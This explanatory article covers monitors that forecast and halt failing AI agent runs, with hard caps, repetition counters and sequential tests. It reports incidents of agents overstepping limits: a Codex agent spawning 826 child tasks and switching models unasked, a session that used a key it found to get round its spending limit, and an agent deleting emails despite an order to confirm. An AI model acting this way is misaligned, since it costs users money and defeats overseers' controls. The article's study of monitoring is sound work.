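A monitor can save many tokens even if it can only tell hard tasks from easy ones. Suppose an agent tries 100 tasks once each. It has a 90% chance of solving each of 50 easy tasks and a 10% chance of solving each of 50 hard ones, so it solves about 50. A monitor that stops every attempt at a hard task after one round keeps about 45 of those successes, or 90%. If all runs are equally long, it also saves almost half of the tokens. These results resemble those of Ruan and colleagues, yet the monitor's within-task AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

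The monitor would achieve those savings by stopping work on every hard task, including the five that the agent would have solved. Restarting a stopped run would not help, because the new attempt would have the same 10% chance. A developer who wants to rescue bad attempts needs a monitor that distinguishes them from good attempts at the same task.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues asked how accurate such a monitor would have to be. Using recorded runs, they counted how many different tasks an agent could solve with a fixed number of tokens. With 2 million tokens, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 162 tasks when they were chosen by estimated difficulty and token use, compared with 53 when it took them in turn. For Laguna-XS.2, adding a real monitor that could stop runs after five turns did not increase the number of solved tasks.

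In simulations with monitors of different quality, stopping runs began to help Laguna-XS.2 once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. Early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. The required AUROC depends heavily on the setting. For Qwen3-Coder-480B, even a perfect monitor did not help with budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens, but it did with 25 million.

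The two papers therefore measure different benefits. Ruan and colleagues count tokens saved while keeping a set share of successes, whereas Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count tasks solved when the agent can spend its tokens on any task. A developer who has to attempt every task once may still benefit from a monitor that fails by the second measure.

### Training on attempts at the same task

A monitor can learn from pairs of runs on the same task with different outcomes. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to train FailFast, a small language model that monitors coding agents by reading the bug description and the agent's last eight steps. With a target of 5% false stops, it caught 30.5% of the failing runs by Qwen3.6-27B and saved 20.4% of all tokens. A rule based only on the number of steps caught 19.8% and saved 11.4%. FailFast also saved 14.6%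 to 16.0% of tokens on three other models whose runs it had not trained on.

However, Wang and colleagues turn off FailFast's alarm for the first 20 steps because earlier warnings were too noisy, so it does not predict failure from the start of a run.

FailFast also gets much of its accuracy from the task. With a target of 15% false stops, it caught 58.1% of failing runs. The agent's behavior adds useful information, but a version given only the bug description and the number of steps taken, without the recent steps themselves, still caught 44.9%, about three-quarters as many.

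Restarts also show how strongly the outcome depends on the task. Wang and colleagues set their monitor to a target of 25% false stops and restarted each stopped run from scratch. The new attempt succeeded 72.5% of the time when the stopped run would have succeeded, but only 20.2% of the time when it would have failed. The two attempts shared only the task and the model, so the difference must come mainly from the tasks. Gains and losses almost canceled out, so the share of tasks solved rose only from 66.6% to 66.8%. When the new attempt could reuse the old one's edits, the share rose to 71.8%, but the agent used 43.8% more tokens than without a monitor.

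### A predictor that can abstain

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, compare each run with graded runs of the same task. They embed every action and every response from the environment. For most tasks, they had about 33 graded runs to learn from. Their best simple classifiers separated successful from failed runs of the same task with average AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model and the benchmark.

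These figures are far above 0.55, but they are for completed runs, which may contain clear signs of the result. The classifiers also had examples of success and failure on the same task, which a monitor would not have for a new task.

Gill and colleagues also trained a version that predicts a run's outcome from its first steps and stops the run only when it is confident of success or failure. At a confidence threshold of 0.9, it stopped 45% of customer-service runs and was right about 84% of those, which saved 20% of all steps. On a test of calling software functions, it stopped 37% of runs with 90% accuracy and saved 16% of steps. On medical diagnosis, its predictions were near chance, but it let most runs continue.

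The option to abstain is useful because some runs become predictable earlier than others. These accuracy figures are hard to compare with an AUROC because accuracy depends on how often the agent succeeds. On a task that the agent solves 80% of the time, always predicting success would be 80% accurate. The savings also include runs that the predictor stopped after predicting success, and stopping those runs doesn't help someone who needs the finished work.

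This method suits training agents, where a model attempts the same task many times and the trainer needs only the grade. In one experiment, a conservative setting reduced computation by 10% without lowering the trained model's score. A more aggressive setting reduced it by 47%, but the model solved 31.9% of test tasks instead of 35.0%.

### A monitor for newer agents

Most of the agents discussed so far use small or older models. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a small outside monitor on graded coding runs and tested it on GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The monitor reads the number of steps taken and the last three actions and responses. After five steps, its AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.65 in all four combinations of agent and benchmark. Each agent ran each task only once, so these scores come from comparing runs on different tasks and may partly reflect how hard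 the tasks were.

The thresholds also worked poorly on other sets of tasks. Liang and colleagues set the threshold for GPT-5.6 Luna on one set of coding tasks, aiming for 5% false stops, and then applied it to two other sets.

| Benchmark | Failing runs stopped | Successful runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 |

The monitor's false-stop rate was 1.0% on the first benchmark and 27.8% on the second, where most of the runs it stopped would have succeeded. It ranked runs almost equally well on both. Liang and colleagues suggest that successful runs on the second benchmark were longer and so faced more checks, but those runs may also have had higher risk scores. The certificate that Ruan and colleagues describe would not prevent the higher rate, because it holds only for runs like those in the sample.

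### Can agents predict their own failure?

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, asked five models to forecast their own runs. They recorded each run and then, for every turn before the last, showed the model the run up to that point. The model had to either estimate how much more it would need to spend or declare the task impossible.

In a warehouse-planning task where half of the goals were reachable, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made poor forecasts after the first turn. Both scored 33.3% on a measure that gives equal weight to feasible and impossible cases, the same score a model would get by always answering "feasible".

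The models also detected failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still output "feasible" more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was gone. Even so, stopping each run at the first "impossible" saved 28% to 64% of the tokens that failed runs used, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Repeated questions may explain how a model can be too optimistic at most turns and still save so much. If it has a 20% chance of answering "impossible" at each of five turns, and the answers are independent, it has a 67% chance of doing so at least once. But Lin and colleagues report that the models also wrongly answered "impossible" in 2.2% to 6.6% of the forecasts for successful runs. Those rates are per forecast, so repeated questions can stop a larger share of successful runs.

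### Where a failed run is lost

All of these monitors try to estimate an agent's chance of success from a record of its run. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured that chance directly in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They rebuilt the exact state of the agent's files and conversation at many points in a failed run, restarted the agent several times from each point, and counted how often it succeeded.

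Shen and colleagues first had Qwen3.6-27B attempt 150 coding tasks eight times each. It solved 77 tasks every time and 28 tasks never. For these 105 tasks, the task alone was enough to predict the result of all eight attempts, which helps explain why difficulty dominates pooled scores. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes, and they took their failed runs from those.

They then looked for two points in each of 47 failed runs. The decisive step is the one with the largest drop in the chance of success. The point of no return is the step from which they could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15% and would stay there. The decisive step came 28% of the way through the typical run, and the point of no return typically came six steps later. In a run of average length, about 61 steps, the decisive step would come at around step 17.

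In one run, the drop happened at step 6, when the agent searched for a file and then focused on the wrong part of the program. Nine of 32 restarts from before that step succeeded, but none of the 32 from after it did. A single step accounted for at least half of the loss in 17 runs, while in the other 30 the chance of success fell gradually over several steps. Even with hundreds of restarts per run, the method often could not identify the decisive step exactly, so its position is less certain than that of the point of no return.

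These measurements imply a limit on early forecasts. Before the first action, every attempt at a task has the same chance of success, so no monitor can have a within-task AUROC above 0.5. Suppose that after a few steps, half of the attempts have an 80% chance of success and the other half have a 40% chance. A monitor that ranked the attempts by these exact chances would have an AUROC of only 0.71, because many of the weaker attempts will still succeed and some of the stronger ones will fail. If the weaker half had no chance, the AUROC would be 0.92. A value of 0.84 or more therefore requires that many of the failing runs already have almost no chance of success.

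Even after the decisive step, the drop in the agent's chance of success can be hard to see. In 35 of the 47 runs, the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit, and the action was usually reading a file. Four large language models that read the complete runs named the decisive step in only 7 of 188 answers. At about two-thirds of the steps they marked as the first mistake, the agent's chance of success did not fall. The labels that Pan and colleagues use also call for caution, because a language model chose them by reading failed runs.

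Shen and colleagues found 30 runs in which starting over early, at step 7 on average, looked clearly better than continuing. Restarting at those points succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% for continuing. The true gain is probably somewhat smaller, because the method selects points where the estimate for continuing happens to be low. Restarting every run at step 10 would have lowered the success rate by 7 percentage points, because it would also have interrupted runs that were about to succeed. The early steps of these 30 runs contained useful information, but finding it took an average of 331 restarts per run, far too many for a live monitor.

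## How should a monitor decide when to halt a loop?

Some runaways are easy to stop without a forecast. Churchill's *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (2026) retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. An agent at a global financial-services company was reconciling anomalies in the accounting ledger when it came across a corrupted null value, a marker for missing data, and the tool it called to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to correct the record and made more than 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour. The bill was about $50,000 (Pogorelec, *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, 2026). The agent could also write to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

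That is about $3.33 per call, at more than four calls per second. A cap of 100 calls would have stopped the agent after about 24 seconds and $333. A monitor could have spotted trouble even earlier, because a tool had failed and the agent kept returning to the same record.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs*, reports a second, unconfirmed case in which a user asked OpenAI's Codex to check a product's interface. The agent reportedly created 826 child tasks, switched to a more expensive model, and went on to work on the login system, audits and the product's release, at an estimated cost of $78,000.

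The $78,000 figure is hard to reconcile with the logged token counts. One group of 104 child tasks logged about 147.9 billion tokens. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, another user reports paying roughly $453 for 62.2 million tokens, or about $7.28 per million. At that price, the 104 tasks would have cost over $1 million. The count may include the same history many times, billed at a steep discount, which could explain the gap, but the $78,000 figure is best treated as a rough guess.

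If the estimate is right, the average child task cost $94, and a cap of ten tasks would have held the total to about $940. Setting that cap would not have required estimating the growth factor of the branching process described earlier. Ten child tasks are already excessive for an interface check, and so is an unrequested switch to a more expensive model.

### When does halting pay?

Most failing runs cost far less than these two and look much healthier. For them, the decision depends on what halting saves and what it gives up. Let p be the probability that the run will fail, c the cost of letting it finish, and V the value of success, meaning what the finished work is worth minus c. Halting pays when

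pc > (1 − p)V,

which is the same as p > V/(V + c).

Suppose a bug fix is worth $33 and the run needs another $3 to finish, so V, the net gain from continuing if the run succeeds, is $30. Halting is worthwhile only if the probability of failure is above 30/33, or about 91%. The money already spent doesn't matter, because halting won't recover it.

| Cost left | Value of success | Halt if the probability of failure is above |
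|---|---|---|
| $3 | $30 | 91% |
| $10 | $30 | 75% |
| $30 | $30 | 50% |
| $90 | $30 | 25% |

In the scoring example from the first section, a monitor flagged 15 failing runs and 8 that would have succeeded. If each run had $3 left to spend and $30 at stake, halting all 23 would save $45 on the failing runs and give up $240 on the others. Halting would be worthwhile only if each run had more than $16 left to spend.

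The rule also makes it hard to justify halting after only a few steps. Suppose a fix is worth $40 and a run takes 20 steps at $1 each. The run is worth starting if the probability of failure is below 50%. After two steps, $18 of spending remains, so halting is justified only if the probability of failure is above 55%. After 15 steps, the threshold is 87.5%. A run that was worth starting is therefore worth continuing unless new evidence raises the estimated probability of failure or the expected cost. A coding agent's first few turns rarely provide such evidence, since monitors could barely distinguish good attempts at a task from bad ones that early.

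If left running, a failing run will often spend more than a successful one. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study of 9,374 coding runs in which an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones. Suppose a successful run would need another $3, but a failing one would use up the remaining $20 of its budget. The left side of the rule becomes p × $20, and the threshold falls from 91% to 60%. A loop without a budget has no upper limit to put into the rule, which is one reason to set a hard cap before adding a forecast.

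The rule needs an actual probability, but AUROC only measures how well a monitor ranks runs. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, the "critic", to predict whether an agent would fail. The critic's AUROC was 0.94, but for GLM-4.7, one of the three agents, the critic's confidence differed from its accuracy by about 36 percentage points on average. A standard correction reduced the gap to 15 points, which is still too large for a decision that depends on whether the probability is above 91%.

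### Harm to other people

So far the rule counts only the operator's own costs. In the accounting case, the disrupted transactions may have cost other people money that was not part of the $50,000 bill. To include such losses, let H be the expected harm to others from continuing, minus the expected harm to them from halting. Halting then pays when

pc + H > (1 − p)V.

Suppose a run has a 10% chance of failing, with $3 left to spend and $30 to gain if it succeeds. Halting would give up an expected $27 in value and save an expected $0.30 in wasted spending, so it pays once H, the expected damage from continuing, is above $26.70. If the agent could do $5,000 of damage, a slightly more than 0.5% chance of that damage would be enough to justify halting.

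An agent can therefore be worth stopping even when it is very likely to finish its task. For example, it might correct a ledger but send a payment twice along the way. Churchill recommends giving agents only the access their task requires. If the accounting agent could only have proposed corrections for someone else to apply, it might still have wasted money, but it could not have changed the billing databases.

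### Hard caps come first

A hard spending cap works best when the program checks it before every call. The program adds the next call's maximum cost to the amount already spent and blocks the call if the total would exceed the cap.

Alerts based on the bill arrive too late. InfoQ (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud service logs a call within minutes, but the call's cost appears in the billing data a day later. Even an alert on the log can be slow for a loop like the accounting agent's, which spent over $800 a minute and would have cost more than $4,000 during a five-minute delay.

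Developers need caps on steps, spending and child tasks. A step cap alone doesn't limit spending, because steps can become more expensive as the history grows, and a spending cap alone may allow thousands of cheap but harmful actions.

Child agents also make budgets harder to enforce. Vaughan (2026) summarizes a catalog of 63 budget overruns from 2023 to 2026. In one recurring fault, each child agent receives the parent's full budget, so three children can each spend all of it. In the five-way tree from the first section, if the parent and its 155 descendants each had $10, they could spend $1,560 in total.

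In Codex, the main agent and all its children draw on one shared token budget (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets*). Codex sends reminders as the budget shrinks and ends the turn when it runs out.

Agents that share a budget can still overspend it if several of them check it at the same moment. Suppose $10 is left and five agents each want to make a call that could cost $4. All five see enough money and go ahead, and together they could spend $20. If the program instead reserves $4 before each call, it allows two calls and blocks the other three.

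Limits on child tasks need similar care. *Sub Agents are Fully Hydrating Parents Context*, another post on OpenAI's forum, gives a Codex setting that allows at most two child agents at once. This limits how fast costs grow, but not the total, because 826 children could still run two at a time. The number of children is also a poor guide to price. Vaughan (2026), in *The Ultra Mode Trade-Off*, describes child agents that ran at the parent's most expensive setting even when their tasks were meant for a cheaper model.

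Some limits can be bypassed or exceeded. The user who paid $453 had split a large image and video job across ten Codex sessions. One session reached its subscription limit and, instead of stopping, wrote scripts that called OpenAI's paid service with a key it found in the project folder. It made 1,917 requests in a day. The user's bill for July was $812.47, although the account's spending limit was set to $600.

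An instruction in the prompt is even weaker. The accountants' body ICAEW reports that Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, told an agent to confirm before acting, but it still deleted emails from her inbox. The agent had lost the instruction because the inbox was so large, and Yue had to switch off the computer to stop it. The mechanism that stops an agent must therefore be outside the agent's control.

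Attackers can also induce such loops. The security organization OWASP ranks unbounded consumption sixth among its 2026 risks for language models, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*.

The best cap depends on how long successful runs take. A developer who sets the cap at the length of the longest of 299 successful runs can be 95% confident that it will stop at most 1% of similar successful runs in future, by the same calculation as for the gates in the previous section. Such a cap may be too low for unusually hard tasks. Most caps that suit ordinary problems would have stopped the model before it solved the competition problem that took it 80 iterations.

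### Count repetitions and results

A cap must be high enough for the longest legitimate job, so a small job can waste a lot before reaching it. In *GPT-5.6*, a third forum post, a user describes a Codex session that made about 25,000 calls and restarted 76 times without producing any results. The user's larger jobs earlier that month had made more calls and finished normally, so a call limit high enough for those jobs would not have stopped this session. A limit on restarts, or on calls since the last result, would have stopped it much sooner.

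The simplest repetition counter records each call's tool name, input and output. If the same combination occurs several times in a row, the program pauses the agent. With a limit of five, a loop that costs $3.33 per call would waste about $17 before the pause.

However, exact matching can miss a loop like the accounting agent's. An agent trying to force a correction through may word each attempt differently, even though every attempt concerns the same record and fails. Counting failures per record would catch this and still allow the agent to make calls on hundreds of different records, which is normal for reconciling a ledger.

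A counter could mistake repeated checks on a long download for a loop. These checks can have their own time limit, or the program can wait and notify the agent when the download is complete.

### Use forecasts to pause before using them to kill

Caps and counters still let through a run that does something different at every step but will fail anyway. A forecast could help catch such a run, and a monitor might base it on the hidden states, the recent actions or the falling entropy discussed in earlier sections. The monitor should not treat small changes between drafts as evidence of success, because a text can settle on a wrong answer.

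The response to an alarm matters as much as its accuracy. Suppose that 65% of flagged runs will fail, that each run has $20 left to spend, and that a success is worth $30 after subtracting that $20. The threshold for halting is a 60% chance of failure, so the monitor should halt these runs. Letting them continue would lose an average of $2.50 more per run than halting them.

The program could instead pause each flagged run and have a person review it for $2. If the reviewer always judged correctly, only the 35% of runs that would succeed would continue, for an average gain of 0.35 × $30 − $2 = $8.50 per flagged run. If the reviewer misjudged one in five of the runs that would succeed and one in five of those that would fail, the average gain would be $3.80. In this example, having a person review flagged runs is therefore better than halting them all, which is better than letting them all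 continue.

Asking for a review is less useful when little of the budget is left. If only $3 remains, wrongly continuing wastes at most $3, so a $2 review would rarely be worth it unless the agent could do harm.

Other mild responses include summarizing the history and restarting the run, but neither reliably fixes the problem. Summaries prevented only some of the loops in terminal agents, and restarting coding agents from scratch barely changed the share of tasks they solved. Both are still easier to undo than killing a run, if the program keeps the old history and files.

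### Interventions can lower success

Vasudev and colleagues tested what happens when a monitor acts on its predictions. When their critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the program either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context. Each run had at most 15 actions and three interventions. They tested each response with and without the correction to the critic's confidence, making four versions.

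The three benchmarks were HotpotQA, GAIA (a set of tasks for general assistants) and ALFWorld (the text game about household chores). Each cell shows the success rate of the agent on its own, then the range across the four versions.

| Agent | HotpotQA | GAIA | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% → 49.7–54.7% | 18.9% → 8.9–14.5% | 5.8% → 6.9–8.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% → 66.7–70.3% | 34.4% → 23.3–31.1% | 14.7% → 13.4–15.8% |
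| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% → 34.7–38.5% | 46.7% → 12.2–16.7% | 16.1% → 15.3–16.6% |

On HotpotQA and GAIA, no version raised any agent's success rate, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell by at least 25 points. GAIA had only 30 tasks, so its figures are less certain. On ALFWorld, the only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen-3-8B. Three of the twelve ALFWorld results are slightly below the agent's rate without intervention, although Vasudev and colleagues write that no intervention lowered performance there.

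They explain the losses with two rates. The recovery rate r is the share of failing runs that succeed with the intervention, and the disruption rate d is the share of successful runs that fail with it. If p is the share of runs that fail without help, the success rate changes by

pr − (1 − p)d.

The intervention therefore helps only if p is above d/(r + d). For MiniMax-M2.1, disruption was 7.3 times as common as recovery, so intervening would help only if at least 88% of its runs were going to fail. On HotpotQA, only 36% of its runs failed.

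Killing a run is the extreme case of this formula where r is zero, because a killed run cannot recover. The success rate can then only stay the same or fall, so the only benefits are the money saved and the harm avoided. Restarting a failing run gives it some chance to succeed.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend a pilot test on 50 tasks before using an intervention. In their pilot with Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, about 89% of runs failed, r was about 12%, and d was about 56%. The failure rate was above the 82% threshold, so the formula predicted a gain, which it put at 4.7 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, undoing actions did raise the success rate, but only by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

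An agent with a success rate near 10% solves only about five of 50 tasks per attempt, so the pilot estimates the disruption rate from very few runs. Chance also affects both the disruption and recovery rates. If every task had an 11% chance of success and the intervention did nothing, it would still appear to disrupt 89% of the successes and recover 11% of the failures. A fair pilot would also run the agent twice without the intervention and subtract the changes between those runs.

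A better critic might not help much. Vasudev and colleagues calculate that even perfect failure prediction would raise success by at most 4 to 8 points, because agents often handle mid-run corrections badly. Replacing the critic with a model 23 times as large did not improve AUROC. They suggest letting several runs finish and choosing the best result, which avoids interrupting them but uses more compute.

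### Stopping halfway can do damage

Halting an agent can leave its work in a worse state than if it had finished or never started. An agent moving $500 between two ledgers may have removed the money from one but not yet added it to the other. If an agent is halted after sending a payment but before recording it, a restarted copy would find no record and might pay again.

Developers can reduce these risks in several ways:

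- **Stop between actions.** The monitor waits for the current action to finish unless waiting would do more harm.
- **Group linked changes.** Databases can apply a set of changes either completely or not at all, so an interruption cannot leave half of them in place.
- **Number the payments.** If every payment has a unique number, the bank's system can ignore a second request with the same number.
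- **Save progress.** A reply reposted as *Codex is unusable with automations* (2026) recommends recording progress outside the chat after each meaningful step, so that a stopped agent can resume from the last good point.

The monitor also has to stop everything the agent started. Ending the main loop may leave child agents, background programs and scheduled jobs running, and these can keep spending money unmonitored.

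The decision also depends on the cost of halting safely. If an engineer needs half an hour to clean up after an interrupted run, letting the agent spend another $3 to finish may be cheaper, even if the agent will probably fail.

### How to check after every step

False alarms add up when a monitor checks a run after every step. The gates in the previous section limit this problem by fixing the number of checks in advance. A sequential test limits the false-alarm rate for the whole run, however often the monitor checks.

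Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, build such a test for agents. It starts with a verifier, which can be any program or model that scores each step. After t steps, the test calculates

M(t) = (probability of these scores in failing runs)/(probability of these scores in successful runs).

The monitor tracks a number, M, that starts at 1 and rises when the scores look more like those of a failing run. For a run that will succeed, M's expected value stays at 1, so Ville's inequality (1939) limits the probability that M ever reaches 1/α to α. A monitor that halts the loop when M reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of halting a run that would have succeeded, no matter how many times it checks.

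Suppose someone starts with $1 and bets at every step, at fair odds, that the run will fail. If the run is going to succeed, these bets neither gain nor lose money on average. The bettor then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, because with a higher chance they could stop there and come out ahead on average.

Suppose the verifier marks each step as good or doubtful, and that 20% of steps are doubtful in successful runs and 50% in failing runs. If the steps are independent, each doubtful step multiplies M by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each good step multiplies it by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

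| Step | Mark | M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Doubtful | 2.5 |
| 2 | Good | 1.6 |
| 3 | Doubtful | 3.9 |
| 4 | Doubtful | 9.8 |
| 5 | Good | 6.1 |
| 6 | Doubtful | 15.3 |
| 7 | Doubtful | 38.1 |

M passes 20 at the seventh step. In this example, the test cannot raise an alarm within the first three steps, because even three doubtful marks in a row bring M only to 15.6. A typical failing run would take 13 steps or more to trigger the alarm. To raise alarms earlier, a developer needs a verifier that better separates good runs from bad ones, or must accept more false alarms.

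In practice, nobody knows the exact probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier for each step to estimate the chance of success from the scores so far, then convert this estimate into M. If an agent normally succeeds 60% of the time and the classifier now gives it a 20% chance, M is (0.8/0.2) × (0.6/0.4) = 6.

Because M is now only an estimate, Ville's threshold no longer guarantees that the false-alarm rate stays within the chosen limit. In Sadhuka and colleagues' main comparison, a method based on that threshold exceeded the limit on two of the three datasets. They therefore set the threshold from past runs. They record the highest value that M reached in each successful run and choose a threshold that few of these values exceed. With their settings, this step alone requires at least 49 successful runs to limit false alarms to 10%, and at least 116 to limit them to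 5%. They found that a few hundred past runs were enough for the whole method to work well.

Tests of the method covered six datasets and three agents. On HotpotQA, with false alarms limited to 40%, the method flagged 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of the failing runs but also 60% of the successful ones, well above the limit.

Even when false alarms are under control, halting may not be worthwhile. On a set of mathematics problems, stopping flagged runs cut token use by 16% but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%. For every 100 problems, the developer loses eight right answers and saves the tokens used by 16 average attempts. That is worthwhile only if a right answer is worth less than the tokens used by two attempts. If the developer used the saved tokens on similar problems, the same number of tokens would produce about 58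 right answers instead of 57.

A developer who worries more about harm than about lost work can reverse the test so that it limits the share of failing runs the monitor misses, though the monitor will then interrupt more good runs. The reversed test suits an agent with access to live payments better than one that drafts text.

Either guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the past runs used to set the threshold. With the same threshold, the StopLoss monitor in the previous section stopped far more successful runs on one set of coding tasks than on another. A sequential test can fail in the same way, so developers need to set the threshold again whenever they change the model, its tools or the kind of task.
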